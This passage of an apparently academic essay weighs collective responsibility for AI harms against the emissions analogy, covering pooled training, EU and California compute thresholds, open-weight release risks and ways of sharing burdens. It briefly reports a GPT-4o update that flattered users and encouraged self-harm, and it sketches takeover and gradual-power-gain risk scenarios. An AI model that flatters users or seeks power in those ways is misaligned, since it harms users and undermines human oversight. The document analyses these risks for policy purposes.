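Lending one machine to a pooled training run is a little like emitting one tonne of carbon dioxide, in that each is a small share of a large total. Emissions add up, however, whereas the Covenant participants averaged their updates. An extra participant therefore let the model learn from more text in that round but didn't make the combined update larger.

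The organisers also kept more participants active than they needed, so that a replacement was ready when someone left. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the run used updates from 16.9 of them. Because of this design, anyone thinking of leaving could correctly say that someone else would take their place.

At one point, though, participation was low enough that the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule to reach their target. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in a round of roughly 21 minutes, so an average of 16.9 participants would need about 80 days of continuous training to process 1.1 trillion tokens. Losing one participant without a replacement would add about five days.

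Avraham and colleagues found a different kind of slack in tests with a smaller model. Training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in combining their results. This resembles the slack in Budolfson's supply chains, except that a missing machine still slows the run. Adding or removing one participant may therefore change when a pooled model is finished without changing its quality.

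Someone who installs the software for a training run and works through an assigned portion of the text is trying to help train the model, while a Sunday driver isn't trying to warm the planet. Lending a machine is therefore closer than driving to joining a common project. On Kutz's account of complicity, this makes each participant accountable for what they do together, even if someone else would have taken their place.

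However, the participants together train a model, and any attack comes later from someone else. They can share responsibility for the model's existence without sharing responsibility for every use of it. On Lepora and Goodin's view, much depends on what participants could foresee. People who helped train a model with 2023-level capabilities had little reason to expect a catastrophe. If a future training run were meant to produce a model that could help novices make biological weapons, participants who knew this could not excuse themselves by saying that they had supplied only one machine in 300.

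Some participants may know very little about the model they are helping to train. The Covenant run rewarded people for useful updates, so someone could assign their chips to whichever network paid best and hardly notice what it was training. In Agora's design, no participant ever has the complete model, so none of them can test it for dangerous abilities. For both reasons, it is fair to expect less of participants and more of the organisers, who can run such tests or refuse to start the training.

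The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose AI models on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission interprets this to mean that when a consortium has different people develop a model for it, the provider will usually be the coordinator, though it might be the consortium itself.

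This works well as long as there is a coordinator. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes community training over the internet with no central point of control, but neither of these runs quite fits that description. Lidin and colleagues adjusted the learning rate partway through and fine-tuned the finished model themselves, and Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, admitted machines through a single gatekeeping program. If nobody filled these roles, the participants would be something like Held's random collection, and regulators would have no one to send the letter to.

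### The one-third rule

People who modify a model in turn usually have no coordinator. The nearest thing to a large, documented chain of such changes is the competition described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Participants spent 70 days in the summer of 2026 trying to improve on the current best version of a model. Each winner's version became the starting point for the next challengers, and there were 203 winners. The participants all knew they were in a contest, so they were less like strangers than most people who fine-tune each other's models. But each chose their own data, hardware and length of training, and the organisers documented no safety training for the result.

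The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, so the Commission's guidelines fill the gap. They use three amounts of compute:

- A model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations.
- Under the Act itself, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.
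- A person or company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

The test for modifiers is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of this. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

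### Eight modifiers

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Eight unconnected actors then modify it in turn, each adding 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The figures in the table are in units of 10²⁴.

| Modifier | Compute already in the model | Added, as a share of that | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9.0 | 30% | 11.7 |
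| 2nd | 11.7 | 23% | 14.4 |
| 4th | 17.1 | 16% | 19.8 |
| 8th | 27.9 | 10% | 30.6 |

None of the eight modifications passes the one-third threshold, yet the finished model has taken about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, three times the amount that triggers the presumption. The total passes 10²⁵ with the first modification. If the original company had done the extra training itself, the Commission would have counted it as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the company would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks. Because other actors did it, it is unclear whether anyone has to notify the Commission.

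The Commission's rules for modifiers compare a single modification with "the original model" and do not mention successive modifiers. "The original model" could mean the model the company first trained or the version each modifier started from. Both readings give the same result here, because each modifier adds 30% of the compute used to train the company's model, which is at most 30% of the compute used for the version they started from. Under the second reading, however, total compute could grow much faster. If each of the eight modifiers added just under a third of the compute already used, the total would be multiplied by nearly (4/3)⁸, or about ten, and none of them would become a provider under the one-third test.

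In such a case, the Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, whatever its training compute. It could also argue that the one-third figure is only indicative. But the resulting duties apply to a provider, so the Commission would still have to explain why the eighth modifier counts as a provider when the seventh, who did just as much, does not.

The rule for modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute is oddly stricter when the original model is less worrying. If the original does not count as posing systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²³. A modifier who used 2.7 × 10²⁴ would exceed that about 80 times over and become a provider. If the original does count as posing systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, so a modifier who used the same amount would stay below it and not become a provider.

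California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or other material modifications by the developer, so a company can't avoid the threshold by dividing its own training into stages. The eight-modifier model is well below this threshold. If every figure were ten times larger, the total would exceed it, but the original company would have used only 9 × 10²⁵ operations and each modifier 2.7 × 10²⁵. Because the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that developer has used or intends to use, it appears to have much the same gap.

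For now the example is rather artificial, because 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations is a lot of compute for a modifier. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) announced a training run of about that size for the largest model his team had ever trained, and they expected it to take three months. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 systems, each with 72 chips. Eight organisations able to do this would hardly be small users, and a regulator could probably find them. The gap will matter more as compute becomes cheaper, and the Commission expects more modifiers to become providers over time.

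A company that uses several accounts to pose as eight companies is a single actor evading the rules. Regulators can address this by checking who controls the accounts, and they do not need a theory of shared responsibility to do so.

### Why most modifiers are exempt

An obvious fix would be to count all the compute used to train a model and hold responsible whoever takes the total over the threshold, but a hobbyist whose weekend fine-tune carried a model from just below 10²⁵ operations to just above it would then owe duties written for the largest AI companies. The previous contributors, who did nearly all the training, would owe nothing extra. The hobbyist resembles the shopper in Kagan's example who happens to buy the 25th chicken and so triggers the butcher's next order, except that here the law would penalize the person who happened to cross the threshold.

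The Commission exempts small modifiers mainly for practical reasons. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and should not be "unduly burdened" for small changes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then, for a model without systemic risk, they have to document only their own changes.

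The number of fine-tunes on Hugging Face is one reason not to require a full set of documents for each. Under such a rule, many people would give up, others would ignore the law, and officials would have little time left for the few modifications that matter. Most fine-tuning is also tiny compared with the original training. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chat assistant by training it on 14.8 billion more tokens, a little over 1% of what it had already processed.

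A limit relative to the original model makes sense because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one, so a single fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify large models. But the permitted amount grows with the original model's training compute. Someone who modifies a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations can add nearly 3 × 10²⁵ without becoming a provider, which is more than it takes to train a new model that the Act would presume to pose systemic risk.

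SB 53 also protects small companies by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This threshold makes sense as a way to spare developers who can't afford compliance, but less so as a way to catch dangerous models, since an organisation with little money can release one too.

### What compute does not measure

Everyone who argues for these exemptions assumes that a small amount of compute makes a small difference. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. They can also estimate it before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested.

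One problem is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train when the Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025 could be matched with only 10²⁴ by late 2027. The plausible range for the halving time is 5.3 to 13 months, but even at 13 months the compute needed would fall tenfold in under four years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

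Models can also become more capable with little or no further training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give several examples in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. A model with only 4 billion parameters matched much larger reasoning models when it was allowed to do more computing for each answer. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model tools such as a debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw. Specialised data can have an even larger effect, and the paper cites research in which it improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Of these changes, only the small amount of training on specialised data would move a modifier closer to the one-third line.

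Compute is an even worse measure of each person's contribution. In the eight-modifier example, the original company supplied 29% of the compute and each modifier about 9%. If seven of the modifiers taught the model to translate poetry and the eighth taught it to design viruses, all eight would have equal shares. Someone who used almost no compute to remove the model's refusals would have a share close to zero, even if no attacker could have used the model before.

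Some compute contributes nothing to the finished model. In the Teutonic competition, only 203 of 2,163 challenges won, so most challengers' work was not used. A loser who trained for weeks could easily have used more compute than a winner who had a good idea. The final model still averaged 62% on eleven standard tests, compared with 58% for Covenant-72B, which has about eight times as many parameters.

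Compute totals are most useful for deciding which models to examine first. Anyone examining a model that has been modified eight times needs to know about all eight modifications, but a modifier who reports only their own compute does not disclose the other seven.

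## How the AI cases differ from emissions

Adding up the compute behind a model treats each operation like a tonne of carbon dioxide, as if each one did its own small share of the damage. This is nearly right for warming, because each tonne adds about as much warming as the last. Contributions to the spread of AI mostly combine in other ways, so an argument that works for emissions may fail for AI.

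### Four ways of combining

Economists met the same problem with public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit a whole community whoever provides them. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) noted that economists had traditionally assumed a community gets the sum of what its members provide. But sometimes the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. If each household builds the sea wall along its own stretch of shore, the water comes in at the lowest point. In other cases only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

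Harms can combine as a sum, in which each unit adds its own harm. Suppose three people emit one, two and three tonnes of carbon dioxide. At Broome's rate of four hours of lost life per tonne, their emissions take away 4, 8 and 12 hours, or 24 in all.

When contributions combine as a maximum, only the most capable one counts. Suppose three open-weight models can break into hospital networks. The weakest can get into 40 networks, and each of the other two can get into those 40 and the same 20 more. Intruders will use one of the better models, so 60 networks are at risk. Withdrawing either of the better models alone would protect no networks, but withdrawing both would protect 20.

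When the chances of completing each step are multiplied together, every step is necessary. Suppose 800 people want to carry out an attack, and each must find a capable model, remove its refusals and rent a machine to run it. If half the people who reach each step fail at it, 100 complete all three. Making any one step impossible would stop all 100.

In a threshold case, nothing happens until enough people have contributed. Suppose a pooled training run needs at least 100 machines to finish, and each owner supplies one. If exactly 100 owners take part, any one of them could prevent the model by leaving, but if 120 take part, no single owner could.

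| Form | Joint result | Prevented by removing one contribution alone | Total of those figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 24 hours of lost life | 4, 8 or 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum | 60 networks at risk | 0 for each model | 0 |
| Product | 100 attacks | 100 for each step | 300 attacks |
| Threshold, 100 machines | 1 model | 1 for each machine | 100 models |
| Threshold, 120 machines | 1 model | 0 for each machine | 0 |

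The separate effects add up to the whole only when each contribution adds to the harm independently of the others, which is why Callahan and Mankin could leave out one oil company at a time and get sensible answers. Someone using the same method on the AI cases would conclude that neither of the two better models put any network at risk, and would attribute 300 attacks to the three steps when only 100 took place.

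Prevention also works differently when the chances of getting past each step are multiplied together. If one step becomes twice as hard, so that a quarter of people get past it instead of half, attacks fall from 100 to 50. Doing the same at a second step prevents only 25 more. A government can therefore concentrate on whichever step is cheapest to obstruct, whereas avoiding one tonne of emissions does nothing to reduce the rest.

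### Which form fits which case

The warming from emissions is close to a sum, although some of the damage it does, such as flooding behind a wall, has thresholds.

The wrongs done with fine-tuned image models also add up, so fake sexual pictures of ten women amount to ten wrongs. But models of the same woman combine more like a maximum, because a user needs only the one with the best likeness. The contributions to each picture combine like a product, because the picture requires a base model, an add-on and a user, and can't be made if any of them is missing. A single case can therefore involve a sum, a maximum and a product.

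In a chain of altered language models, the contributions mainly multiply, so removing any necessary link prevents the outcome. Where a link has substitutes, as with the two compressed copies in the hospital break-in, its contribution is roughly that of the most effective substitute.

Successive open-weight releases come closest to a pure maximum. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of general ability. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, scored 323, so the best open score did not change. But Ergo made Kimi's release matter less, because without Kimi the best open score would now be only 14 points lower.

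An index of general ability can hide a large change in one ability. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 tied with an earlier Kimi model, K3, at 60 points on a different general index. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.AI's own tests of attacks on hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. Each dangerous ability has its own maximum, and a release that leaves one maximum unchanged may raise another considerably.

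Models may have different strengths even within one ability. If two models can each break into 60 networks, but only 45 of those networks are vulnerable to both, together they put 75 at risk. Withdrawing either model would protect the 15 that only it can break into.

Tse and colleagues warn that a comparison on release day doesn't show how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections further. A redundant release could also become the starting point for a model that isn't redundant.

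Company safeguards against deliberate misuse follow Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule. Suppose five companies have equally capable models. Four block 95% of dangerous requests, and the fifth blocks only 50%. An attacker who can choose freely will use the fifth, so raising the other four to 99% would achieve nothing. Harms from accidents, by contrast, add up across companies.

Keeping a dangerous ability out of reach is also a weakest-link task, since one release is enough to make it available. Hirshleifer showed that communities come closer to providing enough protection under this rule than when contributions add up, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own shortfall. This is reassuring only if the companies want roughly the same level of protection, because one careless company sets the level for all.

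In pooled training, the participants' work adds up during the run, which can lose some contributions but needs enough machines to finish. Once finished, the model matters only if it is better than the other models available, which is why Covenant-72B probably gave attackers nothing new.

### A tonne and a model compared

| Question | Carbon dioxide | Image model of a real person | Open-weight language model | Machine lent to a training run |
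|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are units interchangeable? | Yes, tonne for tonne | Only models of the same person | Only if attackers can use either equally well | Mostly, within one run |
| Can people copy it? | No | Yes | Yes | No, but they can copy a published model |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by removing as much, at a cost | Hosts can delete it, but copies survive | Hosts can delete it, but copies survive | Only by discarding the model before release |
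| Does it fade? | Very slowly | Hardly | It falls behind but keeps its abilities | The work stays in the model |
| Can anyone measure it? | Yes, in tonnes | Files and downloads, but few of the uses | Test scores, but not the harm | Compute, but not its effect |
| Can anyone offset it? | Largely | No | Partly, by helping defenders | As for the finished model |
| Does harm depend on other people's choices? | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
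| Does the same act help people? | Yes, mostly the emitter | Seldom the person depicted | Yes, including defenders | As for the finished model |

Whether one model can substitute for another depends on price as well as ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could make about 20 attempts with the first model and more than 800 with the second. An attacker with one well-defended target would probably want the better model, but one trying hundreds of poorly defended targets might do more damage with the cheaper one.

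Copying makes it unclear what one unit of contribution is. The amount a driver emits can be measured in tonnes and doesn't depend on what other drivers do. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b once, but Casper and colleagues found that people were downloading it more than three million times a month, so its contribution could be counted as one release or as millions of downloads.

They contrast the release of gpt-oss with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model. When outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody has to install a safer version of an open model, even if the developer publishes one. A weakened safeguard is the easiest of the AI cases to reverse, provided the company still runs the model itself.

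Models go out of date without losing any ability. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, 29 days after the release, that score was 93 days old. A release stops making a difference once somebody publishes an equally useful model, but the danger doesn't fall then, because attackers can use the newer model instead.

The danger falls only if targets become harder to attack, as when a hospital fixes every flaw a model can find. This kind of preparation does not help everyone. A woman cannot make her face harder to use in deepfakes, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that in biology attackers already have the advantage and AI may increase it.

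Fuel bills give a good estimate of how much carbon dioxide someone has emitted, but nothing similar exists for models. In July 2026, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 did not manage the most serious kind of attack, running code of its own choosing, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Z.AI reported a score of 32.2% for the same model on the same benchmark, presumably because the score includes partial successes. Developers can also misjudge their own models. Z.AI acknowledges in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability developed faster than the company expected.

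The harm from a published model nearly always depends on someone deciding to misuse it. Human decisions also affect climate harm. For example, how many people a flood kills depends partly on whether their government built defences. But emissions warm the atmosphere whatever anyone intends, whereas laws and the fear of arrest can deter an attacker from misusing a model.

The same release can also help the people attackers threaten. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping. Attackers benefit too, and Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

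We therefore can't assume that a release does any harm overall. Suppose it leads to 30 hospital break-ins but prevents 50. The 30 hospitals that suffer are probably not among the 50 that benefit. Many of the 30 may be small hospitals with nobody to install the fixes. On Broome's view that justice forbids harming some people for the benefit of others, those 30 hospitals would have a complaint, though mainly against the intruders.

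### Tipping points and lock-in

Some of these contrasts make climate change look simpler than it is. If the world warms enough, the Greenland ice sheet will probably keep melting until most of it is gone, which would eventually raise sea levels by about seven metres. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) estimates the threshold at about 1.5°C, with a possible range of 0.8°C to 3°C.

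If nobody knows where a threshold lies, we can treat it much like a sum. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range of 2.2°C, and that warming ends up somewhere within the range. One tonne adds 4.5 × 10⁻¹³°C, so it has about a 1 in 5 trillion chance of pushing warming past the threshold. Every tonne adds the same small chance, as in Kagan's argument. Tipping points make climate change worse, but we can still estimate the expected harm of a tonne.

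Lock-in makes emissions harder to reverse than they would be for physical reasons alone. A large coal-fired power station may run for 40 years and emit some 200 million tonnes, so the decision to build it matters far more than the first tonne. Good contributions can also spread. People who bought solar panels when they were expensive helped manufacturers learn to make them cheaply, and many others then bought them. Both examples concern technology and investment, where climate change is most like the spread of AI.

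### Decisive and accumulative risk

Some AI harms may build up gradually, as warming does. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by an AI far more intelligent than people. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

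Her illustration is set in 2040. By then, AI has made manipulation and surveillance routine, left household devices open to criminals and put huge numbers of people out of work. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh compares this process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. The comparison fits the slow build-up but not the way the parts combine. Tonnes of carbon dioxide are alike and add up to a single quantity, while the disruptions in her scenario differ in kind and make each other worse.

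Suppose a society has a 1% chance of never recovering from a huge blackout. The chance rises to 3% if people have lost trust in one another or if the banks are fragile, and to 20% if both are true. Each problem alone adds 2 percentage points, but together they add 19. The Shapley value of each is 9.5 points, though 15 of the 19 points arise only when both problems are present.

The AI risk most like the emissions case is the environmental harm from AI's own emissions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes the environmental risk from energy-hungry data centres as linear, building up continuously without a single triggering event.

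Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its chance of recovery. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it isn't evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

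The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is a reason to monitor for warning signs and build simulations. This would be worth trying, but she doesn't estimate where any critical threshold lies. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a billion tonnes of emissions causes, but there is no comparable figure for the loss of trust.

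The contrast may also be too sharp. She treats the decisive picture as the conventional one and uses Nick Bostrom's 2002 work as an example, though she acknowledges that not everyone writing about AI holds it. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2002 work about a "whimper", in which evolutionary pressures slowly wear away human values.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who study whether humanity will survive advanced AI, add that a risk can build slowly and still cause sudden disaster. AI systems might gain power gradually and then destroy humanity all at once.

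Vredenburgh, in a commentary on their work, makes a similar point about probabilities. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system may add a little to the chance of a single sudden catastrophe, as in the example of the ten releases that each added 1.5 percentage points. In such a case the risk accumulates although the harm does not, so people may notice nothing wrong until the catastrophe happens.

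She also describes how slow damage can go unnoticed. For decades before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failures prompted stricter rules until reserves everywhere were too low.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) is about more ordinary harms, which may develop through repeated use of AI without any single event clearly breaking a rule. It is a position paper, and its scenario illustrates such harms but is not evidence that they are occurring. At present, the case for accumulative AI risk is a much stronger reason to look for these harms than to conclude that they exist.

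### Which choices to judge together

When each step adds little risk, our verdict may depend on whether we judge the steps one at a time or all together. Vredenburgh illustrates this with the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids a policy that has a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. The principle would allow a single new AI system that adds almost no risk and brings large benefits, but it would probably recommend caution about all such systems taken together. The principle doesn't determine which set of choices to consider, and she expects politicians to choose a narrow one, as they often have with climate change.

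Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem but think an ideal decision-maker could deal with it. Each year of AI development makes later development more likely, because businesses come to depend on the technology, which makes it harder to give up. An ideal decision-maker would count this snowball effect as part of the risk of going ahead this year. The total risk would also eventually pass whatever limit the principle sets, and development should then stop.

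Vredenburgh had already questioned the second point. The limit is probably vague, so one more system never seems to make the difference, just as nobody can say where green ends in a row of gradually changing colour patches. A government could set an exact limit, as legislators do with speed limits, but it would have to defend a partly arbitrary figure. The snowball effect is a better answer because it gives a reason against this year's step even when that step is considered alone. For the same reason, building a coal-fired power station is worse than its first year's emissions would suggest.

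### Which climate arguments carry over

The argument from expected harm works for AI, because anyone can multiply the chance of each outcome by how bad it would be, however contributions combine. But the shortcut of assigning every contributor the average harm no longer works. Kagan's shopper can use a 1 in 25 chance because she knows nothing about the day's sales. A developer can look up how well existing open models perform, so the developer is more like a customer who has seen Richard's T-shirt sales.

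Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its model would give attackers nothing new and a 10% chance that it would lead to 50 more break-ins a year. The expected harm is five break-ins a year, or 2.5 in total if an equally useful model would appear six months later anyway. Better testing before release could bring the estimate close to zero or raise it tenfold, so the developer has a strong reason to test.

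Parfit's original argument, that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, matters more for AI than for emissions. He later thought the argument was unnecessary where each act adds a little harm, as emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide does. That reasoning does not apply when two equivalent models are public, because neither adds to what attackers can do while the other remains available.

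Parfit's rule that the relevant set is the smallest one that could have prevented the harm gives fairly clear answers here. In the hospital example, the set for the 20 networks that only the two better models can break into is the developers of those models. The set for the other 40 also includes the developer of the weakest model. The second company to publish also meets Parfit's condition about knowledge, since the first company's model is already public.

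The Dutch Supreme Court gave two replies to the "drop in the ocean" defence. It said that accepting the defence would allow every country to escape responsibility, which applies equally to AI companies. It also said that no reduction is negligible, but this reply fails when two models are equal.

Responsibility in the AI cases should not be divided equally per unit, as it might be for emissions. A tenth model identical to the first nine does not make the danger ten times as great, and counting downloads would treat a student's copy like an attacker's. Counting works best for AI-generated sexual pictures of real people, because each picture is a separate wrong, but even there the responsibility falls mainly on the people who make the pictures.

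Offsets also need rethinking, because a developer can't remove a published model from other people's computers the way a driver can remove a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air. The nearest substitute is paying to find and fix software flaws. This may do a great deal of good, but it would have to continue for as long as people use the model, and it protects only those who install the fixes. Nothing similar would work for fine-tuned image models, because helping other women doesn't help the woman in the picture.

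A carbon budget makes sense because every tonne uses up some of it. When the risk depends on the most capable model rather than the total, one strong model could use up a whole budget for dangerous ability, while a hundred weak ones might use none of it. A ceiling on what any open model can do would fit this case better than a quota of releases. The ceiling would still have to account for models that are more dangerous together than apart, and for models cheap enough that attackers can run them hundreds of times. Accidents with chatbots do add up across companies, so something like a budget could still work for them.

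## How responsibility could be divided

Keeping dangerous abilities out of open models would require someone to enforce the limit and someone to pay for the damage when it fails. Countries have argued for decades about how to share similar burdens for climate change. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* reports that climate ethicists have largely settled on three principles, which place the cost on those who caused the problem, those who benefited from it or those who can best afford to pay. For AI, the ability to prevent harm matters more than the ability to pay, since nobody can recall a published model, however much they spend. Another principle assigns duties by role, so anyone who takes on a job, such as testing models or hosting files, also takes on its duties.

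### Contribution, benefit, ability and role

The polluter pays principle makes people pay for what they have caused. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, introduced it in 1974 for the costs of pollution. Mintz-Woo's *Compensation Duties* reviews the objections that many past emitters are dead and that many did not know they were doing harm. A common reply to the first is to charge states and firms, which outlive their members. In reply to the second, some philosophers think that ignorance excuses people only if they would have acted differently had they known, and emissions kept rising after 1990, when the science was widely known. But that rise doesn't prove that earlier generations would also have kept emitting had they known.

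In AI, missing contributors are more likely to have abandoned an account than to have died, and often no firm is responsible for the account. Climate policy also affects who is born, so people in 2200 may owe their existence to the emissions that harm them. This puzzle hardly arises in AI, because the victims of an AI-assisted break-in, for example, are usually already alive when the model is released.

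The beneficiary pays principle instead assigns costs to those who gained, so it can cover people who inherited the gains from pollution. But gains spread quickly, as when an oil company's shareholders and janitors spend their income in shops. Mintz-Woo quotes the political theorist Edward Page's remark that eventually "all existing wealth is to some extent tainted". The principle can also make the wrong people pay. For example, companies that sell protection against AI-assisted hacking gain from the spread of AI, and taking their profits would discourage useful work.

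Mintz-Woo prefers a system in which emitters would pay for the harm they do and receive money for any good. Emitting would be wrong only if they refused to take part. Such a system seems fair for an open-weight model that helps hospitals fix security flaws but also helps intruders find them, though somebody would have to measure both effects.

Dividing duties by ability is appealing when a child is drowning and one person on the beach is by far the strongest swimmer. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) quotes an objection from the philosopher David Miller, that ability combines how effective a person's help would be with how great a burden helping would place on them. The strongest swimmer might, for example, be recovering from an operation. It also seems unfair for one good swimmer to do every rescue while everyone else does nothing. Mintz-Woo adds that being able to help doesn't by itself create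 a duty to do so, and that people with money to spare might do more good by fighting poverty.

Responsibility can depend on a person's role. A lifeguard, for example, has to attempt a rescue even if someone else on the beach swims better. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, applies similar reasoning to AI in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He compares AI with road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and a bar may be liable for serving a drunk customer who then causes a crash. Under his proposal, developers would answer for testing and release, hosts for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what their systems can do without approval, and users for deliberate misuse.

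This works only for jobs that somebody has defined. Unlike a lifeguard, a hobbyist with a single upload has no training or contract. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, warns that in a complex chain some responsibilities can be left to no one.

Page concludes that the burdens of climate change should be divided by a combination of contribution, benefit and ability to pay. Miller also allows for several kinds of connection between people and those they should help. Thom Brooks explains that Miller starts from the conviction that leaving people in suffering that somebody could relieve is intolerable, so we must hold someone responsible for relieving it.

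A combination of principles still needs a way to settle conflicts between them. It helps to separate the reason for holding someone responsible from the burden that follows, as Barry and Macdonald do in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?* Having caused a harm may be reason enough to make someone repair it, but it isn't reason enough to punish them. Different principles could therefore determine who must stop a harm, who must pay for it and who deserves blame.

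### Young's social connection model

The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought these questions put too much weight on finding culprits. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) uses sweatshops as its main example. Clothes may pass through an importer, an exporter and several layers of contractors before they reach a shop, and the American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Factory bosses who abuse their workers are to blame, but they can often say truthfully that competitors would undercut them if they paid more. Retailers and shoppers mostly follow normal rules and mean no harm. Young called the result structural injustice, in which many people's ordinary actions combine to keep a large group under threat of domination or deprivation while others gain.

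She did not want to abolish what she called the liability model, which looks for particular people whose voluntary acts caused a harm. She added a social connection model, under which everyone who contributes to the processes behind an injustice shares responsibility for changing them. It has five features:

- It does not isolate culprits. Punishing a factory manager doesn't release the retailer or the shopper.
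- It questions conditions that the liability model treats as normal, such as the pressure to produce clothes ever more cheaply.
- It looks mainly to the future, because the injustice is still going on.
- Each person is responsible in part, though nobody can isolate what that person's part did.
- People can fulfil the responsibility only by joining with others, for example to campaign for better laws.

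People need not share the responsibility equally. According to Barry and Macdonald, Young later told people to consider four things: their power over the process, how far it privileges them, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others. Even victims can share the responsibility. Sweatshop workers, for example, have the strongest interest in reform and know the most about conditions, although they often need outside support.

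Young's model fits the spread of tools for making sexual pictures of real people, because many separate contributions put women in general at risk. It fits a break-in at one hospital less well, because the break-in has an obvious culprit. Her point about victims applies better to a hospital, which can reasonably be expected to install security fixes, than to a schoolgirl, who can do very little about a classmate with a nudifying app.

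Barry and Macdonald think that Young gave up on liability too soon. She assumed that liability depends on something like the but-for test, which many lawyers reject in cases of overdetermination. Young also worried that blame makes people defensive. Barry and Macdonald reply that campaigns against companies such as Nike drew in ordinary shoppers by giving them someone to blame.

They also find Young's advice hard to apply because it isn't clear which shoppers are "privileged" in her sense. The people who benefit most from sweatshops may be poor shoppers who need cheap clothes, while rich shoppers can more easily afford to change what they buy.

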